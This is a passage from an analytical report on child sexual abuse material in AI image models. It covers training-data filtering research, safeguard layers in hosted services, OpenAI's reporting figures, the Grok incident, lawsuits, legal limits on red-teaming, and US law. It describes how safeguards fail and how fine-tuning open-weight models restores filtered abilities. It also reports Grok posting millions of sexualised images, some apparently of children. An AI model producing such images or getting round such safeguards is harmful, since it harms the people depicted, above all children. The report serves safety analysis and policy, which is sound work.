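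In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley in April 2026, Amazon (2026) said its staff had since reviewed the reported items and found that 99.6 per cent were false positives. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

Amazon's matching threshold was loose, but how loose can only be estimated, because its transparency report gives the number of items scanned only as "billions". If it scanned five billion, the software wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 4,600, roughly ten million times the error rate that the GCHQ experts gave for PhotoDNA. Amazon used the same threshold for cleaning training data and for reporting to NCMEC. A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning, because a developer with billions of pictures loses little by throwing out a million harmless ones, but it makes no sense for reporting, because NCMEC has to spend time on each false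 match.

Amazon also had more information than its reports suggested. In January a spokesperson said the company did not have the data needed for an actionable report. It had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. By April it had found web addresses for the confirmed items, where available, and sent them to NCMEC. If it had recorded and sent the addresses from the start, NCMEC could have tried to get the pictures taken down a year earlier.

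Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they too had found suspected CSAM in training data and reported it. Meta and Anthropic said they search for it, and Anthropic said it had not reported any. McNulty described the other companies' reports as "a handful", but NCMEC later counted more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data from companies other than Amazon, so it is unclear how often companies find it. A company that reports nothing may have cleaner data or may search less thoroughly. Outsiders usually cannot tell which, because few developers publish their training data. Thiel could study LAION-5B only because LAION had made it public.

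### A filtering pipeline

Filtering begins with the choice of sources. Developers can leave out sites where strangers post sexual pictures and nobody checks the ages of the people shown. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensic researcher at Purdue University, told 404 Media that she would not collect images from such forums even for research on identifying abusers. Developers can also start from a collection that has already been cleaned. *MONET* (2026), a public collection of captioned images, kept only those LAION entries that also appeared in the stricter Re-LAION release, which removed 1.29 million pictures.

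The developer then runs a *hash check* against lists of known CSAM, preferably using several lists and fingerprints that tolerate small changes. Thiel thought LAION could have kept out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child safety organisation. LAION similarly concluded that the best current filters were not reliable enough alone, and recommended that dataset builders get hash lists from such organisations.

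*Classifiers* look for images that are not on any list. *MONET* ran three nudity detectors and removed a picture if any of them flagged it, which took out another 1.19 million. If each detector caught 90 per cent of the bad images, wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the good ones, and made its mistakes independently of the others, the three together would miss only 0.1 per cent of the bad images and discard about 3 per cent of the good ones. In practice detectors tend to miss the same difficult pictures, so the real gain is smaller. A later search of pictures similar to a few known sexual ones found nothing more to remove. That left 118.6 million pictures, 2.1 per cent fewer than before.

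A company can remove matching files automatically, but a person should check a match before the company reports it, unless the matching threshold is strict enough to make false matches very rare. The company should also record the web address each file came from, because police and hotlines need it to trace the material and have it taken down.

Deleting abuse images from the training data after a model has been trained is not enough, because the model's weights stay the same. The developer can retrain the model on clean data, which is expensive, or withdraw it. Thorn's analysis for Partnership on AI, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, urges developers and hosting sites to remove models trained on CSAM. A cheaper option is "unlearning", which adjusts the weights to suppress a particular ability. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes such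 methods as a barrier to sexual output that does little damage to a model's other abilities. But *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) warns that suppressing many things at once may make a model forget others that it should keep.

### Images the model never saw

Before Thiel's study, many researchers thought that models produced abuse imagery only by combining adult pornography with innocent pictures of children, according to Fortune (2023). The study showed that some models had also learned from real abuse images. Thiel wrote that these images probably had some influence beyond the model's ability to combine ideas, and that repeated copies of one picture could reinforce a particular victim's likeness. He did not conclude that the real images were the main reason models could produce abuse imagery.

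Removing every abuse image from the training data does not make a model safe, because models can combine things they have only seen separately. Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained a small model on pictures of handwritten digits in which only 5 to 9 appeared in thick strokes, and the model could then draw a thick 3. They had designed it to transfer features in this way, but ordinary image models can also combine what they have learned, for example to draw an astronaut on a horse.

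Under American law, CSAM depicts a person under 18 in sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned to depict only children or only sexual conduct should be much less able to combine them. Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations, and Amazon joined them in April 2024.

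### How well filtering works

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing unsafe pictures from training data. They trained the same image model several times, changing only the amount of training data and the share that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe. This category is broad and includes violence, weapons, nudity and sexual content. The researchers then gave each model 10,000 requests, nine-tenths of them written to draw out unsafe pictures.

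| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Generated pictures judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the unfiltered collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced the share of unsafe pictures, but the share was still 13.6 per cent after Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged. They conclude that the model composed unsafe scenes from training images that were safe on their own. With ordinary requests, about 1 per cent of the pictures counted as unsafe whatever the training data, so filtering mainly affects people who are trying to misuse the model.

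The results for nudity and sexual content are more encouraging, because these categories responded most strongly to the training data. Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open-weight models released between 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe output rose over time, but nudity stayed flat, a pattern they think is consistent with developers filtering sexual images and neglecting other categories. They did not train or test on CSAM, which would have been illegal, so the figures apply to it only by analogy.

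The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. Training on the same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6 per cent unsafe output when the whole collection held eight million images and 26.2 per cent when it held one million. CSAM made up perhaps a few images per million in LAION-5B. If the same pattern holds at such low levels, removing it would change little about what a model can generally do, and the main reasons to remove it would be to protect the children in the pictures and to comply with the law.

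Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the recommendation to remove pictures of children from training data. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures, and the best caught 94 per cent. In a collection of billions, the 6 per cent it missed would be millions of pictures. They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the output. Because they could not lawfully test for CSAM, they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses.

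Filtering made that combination harder to produce, but a user needed at most 12 attempts to get it with high probability. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. At a success rate of 20 per cent, 12 attempts give a 93 per cent chance of at least one success. A filter therefore has to cut the success rate to a tiny fraction of what it was to stop a patient user. A small increase in difficulty helps more on a hosted service, where the company can close the account, than on a private computer.

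The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures, which is some protection. Glasses are a much simpler test than CSAM, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ. They trained on smaller collections than commercial developers use, and expect filtering to be less effective on larger ones because more pictures of children would get past the filter.

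Filtering does not permanently protect open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can train it further. Creţu and colleagues found that this can restore what the filter removed, even when the filter was perfect. They conclude that filtering out images of children gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers and none to models it publishes. Ordinary changes weaken filtering too. When Friedrich and colleagues gave their cleanest model further training on a small set of attractive pictures judged safe, the unsafe share of its output rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, though it remained safer than the models trained on unfiltered data.

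Developers of open-weight models still have reason to filter their training data, because it affects every copy of the model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found that across three generations of Stable Diffusion, stricter filtering of sexual images was associated with less sexual use. Other changes between the versions may explain part of this, as may users' choices. The Register reported that when a filtered version came out, many users disliked it and stayed with an older one.

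### Whether a filtered model is still useful

Developers worry that filtering makes models worse at ordinary pictures, and experiments on this have had conflicting results. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality, but Sundara Rajan and colleagues found a clear one. They point out that a photograph with a gun in it can also teach a model about light, shadow and how people hold things, which is lost if a developer removes the photograph.

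They tested this by treating dogs as the permitted subject and everything else in a standard image collection as forbidden. They trained one model on all the pictures and another only on the dogs. A third model, their own design, was trained on everything but stored what it learned about forbidden subjects in a separate part, which the developer can remove after training. The table shows their results for one of the two types of model they tried. The quality score measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better.

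| Model | Forbidden subjects drawn recognisably | Quality score for permitted subjects | Match with the request (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 67% | 7.92 | 0.68 |
| Trained on permitted pictures only | 2% | 10.72 | 0.48 |
| Separate, removable part | 0% | 8.35 | 0.63 |

The two studies' findings conflict largely because the researchers removed very different amounts of training data. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2 per cent of the pictures, while Sundara Rajan and colleagues withheld 869 of 1,000 categories. Real filtering for sexual content is much closer to what Friedrich and colleagues did.

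Training a removable part of a model on unwanted material is a promising idea for adult sexual content, but developers could not use it for CSAM because they would have to train on illegal images. It also seems unlikely to stop someone from retraining a published model on the missing subject.

Filtering out pictures of children has greater drawbacks. In one of the collections that Creţu and colleagues used, about 7 per cent of the pictures showed a child, but the most sensitive detector removed 27 per cent, so roughly three-quarters of the pictures it removed showed no child. The filtered models were worse at drawing playgrounds, and when asked for a mother they drew older women. A more selective detector reduced some of these effects but caused others. An earlier team removed all people from its training data, which stopped its model from producing them, but few customers would want such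 a model.

For a general-purpose image generator, removing sexual content from the training data looks better than removing images of children. It would probably do little harm to the model's ordinary pictures, and Friedrich and colleagues found that sexual output depends strongly on training data. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", and a vague definition makes a filter miss images. That is a real difficulty, but a developer can remove borderline images too, since losing a few million swimwear photographs would harm a general model less than losing every image of a child.

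## Safeguards in AI services and the legal limits on testing them

A model can make abuse imagery even after its developer filters the training data, so companies that host image generators also control how people use them. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI's controls led to about 75,000 reports to NCMEC. A few months later, xAI's chatbot Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures, some of which appeared to show children, on a social network in under two weeks.

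### The controls in a hosted service

A developer can train the model itself to refuse. If a chatbot passes picture requests to a separate generator, it can refuse before the generator starts. Refusal stops people who ask plainly, but a model that refuses a request in one conversation may accept a similar one in another.

Many services therefore run a separate classifier on each request. The classifier only has to recognise prohibited requests, and the company can update it without retraining the main model. If the user also uploads a picture, hash matching can detect known CSAM, but it cannot flag a school portrait, which is lawful and on no list. To prevent users from turning such a photograph into abuse imagery, the service has to assess the photograph and the instruction together.

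Another classifier can check the finished picture before the user sees it. This catches an illegal image whatever the user wrote, but by then the company's own computers have produced it.

Closing an account and reporting the user to NCMEC limit repeat attempts, though they do not prevent the first image. The report may also lead police to a child, since some people who make this imagery have access to the children it shows.

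Like combined classifiers, the layers work best if they make different mistakes. For example, if users send 10,000 prohibited requests and the model refuses 95 per cent, 500 remain. If the request check stops 80 per cent of those, and the other 100 each produce a picture, an output check that blocks 90 per cent of the pictures lets ten through. If the pictures that reach the output check are also the hardest for it to detect, and it blocks only half, 50 get through.

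### What OpenAI's reports count

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC. TechStory gives the 2024 figures, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the latest.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January to June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

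The number of reports from OpenAI rose 79-fold between the first two periods, but the number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold. A typical report covered several files in 2024 and about one a year later. Much of the widely cited 80-fold rise therefore comes from how OpenAI divided its findings into reports.

A 23-fold rise is still large, but several ordinary changes can multiply to produce one. To take invented numbers, if the number of users doubled, each user uploaded three times as many pictures, and the software caught four times as large a share of the illegal ones, reports of content would rise 24-fold without anyone becoming more likely to offend. All three kinds of change were under way. OpenAI attributed the rise to more users, new features that accept image uploads, and money it had spent on reviewing cases. Growth from 2025 to 2026 was 69 per cent, which is more like what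 one would expect from a growing service whose detection was already in place.

OpenAI's totals also combine reports of child endangerment with reports of CSAM, and do not separate images that users uploaded from images that its models made. OpenAI sends supplementary reports on serious cases and may report the same file more than once if it appears in different accounts.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

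At the time, xAI owned both Grok and the social network X. Users of X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

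The best-known estimate of how many of the images were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH counted 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised and scaled this up to 3,002,712. It identified 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, about one in 200 of the sample, which gave an estimate of about 23,000 over the eleven days.

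The arithmetic is sound, since a random sample containing 101 such images implies a total of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 if CCDH classified them correctly. The classification is weaker. CCDH had to judge age from appearance, and it counted a picture as sexualised if the person was in a sexual position, wore underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or was covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Some pictures of a child in swimwear would meet that definition without being illegal. NAAG nevertheless wrote that the 23,000 images "constituted" CSAM, and others have repeated the claim. The sample supports only the narrower claim that Grok posted around 23,000 sexualised pictures of people who looked like children. Many were probably criminal, but CCDH did not assess each one against the law as a hotline would.

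The New York Times made its own, more conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or at least 41 per cent of the total. It ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and its staff checked a selection by hand. The newspaper gave no figure for children, so the estimate of 23,000 comes from CCDH alone.

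### The company's response

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post on Grok's account on about 3 January included an admission of "lapses in safeguards". It is unclear whether a chatbot's post counts as an admission by the company, and xAI did not answer the New York Times's questions. On 8 January X limited image-making with Grok on its network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

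Musk wrote that month that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, as quoted in Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*. His denial does not strictly conflict with the CCDH estimate, because CCDH also counted clothed children in sexual poses. But an image can be illegal without nudity, so his denial does not settle whether Grok made CSAM.

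The company, now part of SpaceX, gave its fullest account in November 2026, in a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It blamed users who broke its terms and worked to get around its protections. It said it uses classifiers to screen every request and check every output, takes action against accounts, and makes reports to police. These are standard safeguards, but the statement does not establish how well they worked in January, which is what the lawsuits are about.

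### Regulators and attorneys general

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom has made no finding on Grok, and must issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply before making one.

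The European Commission's investigation had also produced no result by early December. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X published three of these assessments without covering Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk. After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That would be a very small team for a service with tens of millions of users, although other teams may have shared the work.

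In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter on 16 January telling it to stop creating or helping to create such images. A group of 35 attorneys general, from Republican and Democratic states and several territories, asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing CSAM and non-consensual intimate images and remove those it had already produced. They also asked how it would act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* lists these demands. NAAG reports that the group also wanted assurance that the company had not merely put the function behind a paywall.

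On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued. Oregon accuses the companies behind Grok and X of misleading consumers about safety, and alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filtering of requests and outputs, and independent evaluation. Its lawyers also cite a rise in reports to NCMEC from xAI and X, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Like OpenAI's, that 88 per cent increase is weaker evidence than it looks. The reports cover suspected child exploitation of all kinds on both services, and a company that tightens its checks during a scandal will report more.

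Citing data given to Congress, Oregon alleges that of more than 135,000 reports xAI sent from 2025 on, fewer than 13,500 at first contained enough information for investigators to act on. NCMEC has since seen improvement in the reports.

### The survivors' lawsuits

A woman using the name Jane Doe sued xAI in a federal court in California on 26 August 2026 (a circulating copy of the complaint is dated 27 August). An abuser filmed her when she was pre-school age, and the recordings have circulated for about 20 years. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on the recordings, and that Grok used them to produce new abuse images of her, which appeared on X. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that she is claiming damages under a statute that gives victims at least $150,000 per violation, and wants the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material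 it holds. The Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* reports that her lawyers also seek to represent other victims, possibly thousands.

The two central allegations need different proof. Her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified the new images by comparing fingerprints (Irish Examiner, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). If the match holds up, it is good evidence that the images derive from her recordings. But a picture made by altering an uploaded recording is much more likely to match than one a model makes from general patterns it has learned, so the match fits misuse by a user at least as well as it fits training on CSAM. To prove the training claim, her lawyers would probably need xAI's own records. They also argue that xAI's terms allow it to train on public posts and Grok's own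 output by default, so any abuse image on X could be used to train a later model (Jankowicz, 2026, *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*). Permission in the terms does not show that xAI used these pictures. The company did not respond to reporters' questions about the suit, and no court has ruled on the claims.

Three Tennessee teenagers began an earlier class action over ordinary photographs that people turned into CSAM with Grok. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, added two plaintiffs in July. One alleges that her stepfather made about 7,000 images from a photograph of her at 11 and traded them. Her lawyers say that xAI's report to NCMEC contained the original, innocent photograph but none of the generated images and no internet address for the user, and that the company did not answer investigators for weeks. If a court confirms this, it will show that a service can detect a crime and meet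 its duty to report it while giving police almost nothing useful.

xAI has meanwhile sued some of its users. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes a July case against a South Carolina man accused of generating CSAM, and in late August the company sued two men facing criminal charges, asking them to pay the costs of their victims' suits. A user can be guilty and a company negligent at the same time, so these suits do not answer the victims' claims.

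### Why testers may have to break the law

Companies usually look for weaknesses by red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users and try to make a system misbehave. Testing for CSAM this way is legally flawed because a tester who gets past the safeguards, and so learns the most, has committed a crime by producing and possessing an illegal image. An attempt that the safeguards block shows only that one request failed.

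NAAG explains that American federal law on child sexual abuse material makes no exception for research or testing. Companies and outside researchers who test models for it do so at their own legal risk, and lawyers may well advise them against it. Pfefferkorn, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argues that the government should encourage companies to maximise the safety of models that tens of millions of people use. The article proposes a safe harbour, which would legally protect testers who meet set conditions.

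NAAG cites a precedent in computer security, where the US Justice Department changed its charging policy so that federal prosecutors do not pursue people who break into systems for good-faith research. A similar policy for CSAM testing would bind only federal prosecutors, so testers could still face state charges. The harm also differs, because a security researcher can find a flaw without creating anything harmful, while a successful CSAM test produces an abuse image, possibly of a real child.

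Two related bills in Congress would not protect testers. The PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act would create a voluntary framework for screening training data, with limited protection from liability, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would protect approved companies that store CSAM for police. It might help NCMEC and police forces use better software, but a developer could not rely on it to test a model.

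In November 2025 British ministers announced an amendment to what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, under which the government can designate bodies such as AI developers and the IWF to test whether models can generate CSAM. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says the amendment responds to the problem that criminal liability had kept developers from testing. The BBC reported that testers would be able to assess models before release. Designating testers suits this subject better than a general defence of good faith, which anyone caught with synthetic CSAM could try to invoke. It also lets the authorities set rules on who sees the images and how testers destroy them.

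The British scheme permits testing but does not require it, so a developer can still release an untested model. The IWF wants the government to require evaluation before release. In a Savanta poll of 2,204 British adults that accompanied the IWF's March 2026 report, 78 per cent agreed that AI companies should have to test for harms before release.

### Testing by proxy

Where direct testing is illegal, firms can test parts of the system separately. They can disconnect the image generator, send prohibited requests to the request classifier, and count how many the classifier stops. This measures the filter without producing CSAM. The proposal by François and colleagues, that NCMEC or the IWF run developers' classifiers on verified images, would test the output check separately. Testers can also check whether a generator will produce adult sexual content and, in a separate test, realistic children.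 If it does both, it is sensible to assume that it could combine them. The test by Creţu and colleagues with children in glasses is a similar proxy.

These methods do not measure how often the whole system fails when its parts work together, which matters most. A request check and an output check may each do well in separate tests and still miss the same cases. Small tests can also be misleading. If testers send 3,000 prohibited requests and none succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, a million such attempts by the public could produce about 1,000 images. An authorised tester in Britain could measure the complete system, but only for developers that cooperate.

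### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and several smaller companies signed commitments called Safety by Design, which Thorn and All Tech Is Human had drawn up. xAI did not sign. The signatories promised to keep CSAM out of training data, to test models repeatedly during development, to assess them before release, and to keep working against misuse after release. American law limits this testing because developers may not perform the most direct test, which is to try to generate CSAM with the model.

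Signatories have since disclosed mostly counts of what they caught, such as OpenAI's two totals, Google's count of known CSAM that users uploaded, and Amazon's count of flagged training data. These figures describe different stages of the process. They don't include how many prohibited requests each service receives or what share succeeds, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the commitments work. In April 2026 OpenAI also published a policy blueprint, with advice from NCMEC and Thorn, that calls for safeguards inside AI systems and better reporting by companies (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026)). The blueprint is a set of proposals and adds no evidence of results.

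Some image models are no longer available on the sites that hosted them for download. In August 2024, eight months after Thiel's study, the company Runway removed an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, the largest such site. Runway said it was retiring, as planned, research models it no longer maintained, and did not mention child safety. In May 2025 another signatory, a site where hobbyists share modified image models, stopped hosting models that reproduce a real person's likeness, after pressure from payment companies. That rule protects real children from some altered images but does not cover models that depict invented children. Removal mainly makes a model harder for newcomers to find.

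### Models that people run themselves

A hosted service's safeguards do not apply to an open-weight model running on a private computer, because no company handles the traffic. Better safeguards at OpenAI or xAI could even move determined offenders to such models, but they would still stop people who want an easy tool, including most students who would use a phone to target classmates.

Some apps fall between the two because their operators run someone else's open-weight model on their own servers. These operators could install every layer of safeguards, but some, including nudification services, have little wish to. The Tennessee plaintiffs argue that the original developer should then share responsibility. They allege that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset containing CSAM. They also allege that when stronger restrictions made a later version less popular, the company dropped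 those restrictions from the next version. If a court accepted the plaintiffs' argument, developers would have a financial reason to make a model safe before publishing it, since they can't control it afterward.

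## United States law

American prosecutors can bring charges over a synthetic image under laws against child pornography, the term federal statutes still use, or under obscenity laws. A child pornography charge generally requires a real child, while an obscenity charge does not, but people have a right to keep obscene material at home. The Supreme Court set these limits between 1969 and 2002 in five First Amendment rulings on free speech. In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limits to images from a generative model and upheld the dismissal of one of four charges against the man accused of making the images.

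### Obscenity at home and recordings of real children

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. The Court rejected Georgia's argument that the state could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity, saying that a government may not dictate what people read or watch in private at home. The right covers only possession, and later rulings let the government stop people from selling obscene material, carrying it across state lines or importing it for private use. In a footnote to *Stanley*, the Court allowed that compelling reasons might justify a ban on possessing some kinds of material.

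Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Jurors judge the work as a whole. They apply their own community's standards to the first two parts of the test but not to the third, as Hall and Carpenter (2026) explain in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a brief for a man convicted over cartoons. Sexual material that does not meet all three parts is protected speech if it involves only adults.

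The Court made a separate rule for children in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). A man had sold an undercover officer two films of boys, and New York's highest court had reversed his conviction because the state's law also covered lawful material such as medical books. The Supreme Court upheld the law and did not require the state to prove obscenity. It reasoned that each recording is a permanent record of a child's abuse and harms the child again as it circulates, and that sales give people a reason to make more. The justices added that an artist who needed a sexual scene involving a child could use a young-looking adult or a simulation.

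In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), a man convicted over four photographs in his home relied on *Stanley*, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures by destroying the market for such images, not to control his thoughts. People can therefore be imprisoned for keeping CSAM that shows a real child, even if the images never leave their home.

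### The 1996 ban and the 2002 ruling

In 1996, Congress extended the definition of child pornography to any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not a child took part. The definition also covered material advertised in a way that "conveys the impression" of showing a minor, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. An adult-entertainment trade association and others challenged the first two provisions. Four federal appeals courts upheld the act, but the Ninth Circuit struck down both provisions, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

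According to the opinion on FindLaw, Justice Kennedy and four colleagues found that the ban fitted neither existing exception to free speech, because it did not require the images to be obscene and making them harmed no child. Its wording would have covered a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene, or a film of *Romeo and Juliet* with adult actors, whatever the merit of the work. *Ferber* did not support the government's case either, because the justices in that case had relied on simulation as a lawful alternative.

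The government offered four other reasons for the ban, and the majority rejected each. The government argued that offenders could use the images to groom children. The Court replied that the state may punish adults who give children unsuitable material, but may not keep speech from all adults because some of it might reach a child. The government also argued that the images whet offenders' appetites. The Court answered that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban, and that the government had shown only a "remote connection" to abuse. It also found it implausible that virtual images would promote the trade in images of real children, since makers would switch to images that carried no risk of prosecution.

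The last argument was that prosecutors would struggle to prove that pictures showed real children if defendants claimed they were computer-made. Kennedy wrote that banning lawful speech to catch unlawful speech "turns the First Amendment upside down". The act let some defendants escape conviction by proving that they had used only adults, but this defence did not cover possession or computer-made images.

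Several justices worried that better technology would weaken this reasoning. Justice Thomas agreed with the result because the government could not name any defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that the images were computer-generated. If technology ever made it impossible to prove that a child was real, he thought, Congress should be free to pass a narrow ban with a proper defence. Justice O'Connor would have kept the ban on computer-generated children, but agreed with striking down the ban on young-looking adults and the "conveys the impression" provision. Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Scalia, would have upheld the whole act. Rehnquist also doubted that the act had deterred film-makers, since *Traffic* and *American Beauty*, two films that the majority said it might reach, had won Academy Awards while it was in force.

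### The PROTECT Act and its obscenity offence

Congress responded the next year with the PROTECT Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) said was meant to "restore the government's ability to prosecute" these cases. The committee assumed that wholly computer-made imagery would remain too expensive to produce for the foreseeable future, so nearly all the material in circulation would still show real children. Hall and Carpenter, who quote the report, point out that almost anyone can now make such imagery cheaply.

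The act rewrote the definition of child pornography. The current text on govinfo covers a computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor. The defendant can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. It is unclear how this defence applies to generative models, because a wholly synthetic image may come from a model trained on photographs of real children. A court would have to decide whether that training counts as using those children. A defendant who downloaded the image may also have no way to prove where it came from, whereas one who made it has the model and perhaps a record of the request.

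Congress also created a new offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, to which this difficulty does not apply. Govinfo's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* gives the text. The section covers any visual depiction, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting, that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. Prosecutors need not prove that the minor exists. One part covers making, distributing or receiving such images, or possessing them in order to distribute them, and another covers simple possession. Someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police has a defence to the possession charge.

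The penalties are the same as for CSAM showing a real child. A first offender who makes, distributes or receives the images faces between five and 20 years in prison. Possession carries up to ten years, or up to 20 if the child shown is under 12.

A second branch of section 1466A covers certain graphic images that lack serious value, without requiring proof of the other two parts of the obscenity test. A federal judge in Iowa held this branch unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008), a case about Japanese comics, and prosecutions are less open to constitutional challenge if they prove all three parts of the test. Prosecutors can usually do this when the images are realistic and show young children. The Supreme Court assumed in 2002 that pictures of young children might be obscene where similar pictures of adults would not be, and the defence lawyers Hall and Carpenter accept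 that most judges and juries would find most child pornography obscene.

Kinsley (2026), in *The Myth Revisited*, reviews obscenity prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and finds that federal cases against producers of adult material have almost disappeared. Prosecutors now use obscenity statutes mainly alongside child pornography charges. In June 2026 a jury in Springfield took about 50 minutes to convict a man of receiving child pornography and of using an AI service to produce obscene images that showed adult celebrities as minors, according to the Justice Department (2026). The obscenity offence covers such images, but the ban on altered images may not, because it protects people who were minors when the picture was made or whose childhood pictures were used to make it.

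Courts have also applied the offence to drawings that nobody could mistake for photographs. Eddie Seaton, Hall and Carpenter's client, was convicted of receiving obscene cartoons. In October 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from North Dakota to Arkansas, upheld the conviction. It reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the child in them is real or fictional. Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to hear the case, arguing that the law should treat a cartoon less severely than an AI image, which someone might take for a picture of a real child.

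Congress also made it a crime to offer or ask for material presented as real child pornography. The Supreme Court upheld that offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008), reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect an offer to supply something illegal. A person who sells synthetic images as recordings of real abuse is therefore guilty, even if no child was involved. A person who offers wholly synthetic images as synthetic is guilty only if the images are obscene.

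### Altered images of real children

The 2002 ruling left the ban on altered images in place because nobody in the case had challenged it. Kennedy wrote that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the recordings in *Ferber*. The ban covers any picture created, adapted or modified so that an identifiable minor appears to be in sexually explicit conduct. Because it includes the word "created", it also covers an image that a model generates from scratch in the likeness of a particular child. Prosecutors have to prove that people could recognise the child, but they don't need to find out the child's name.

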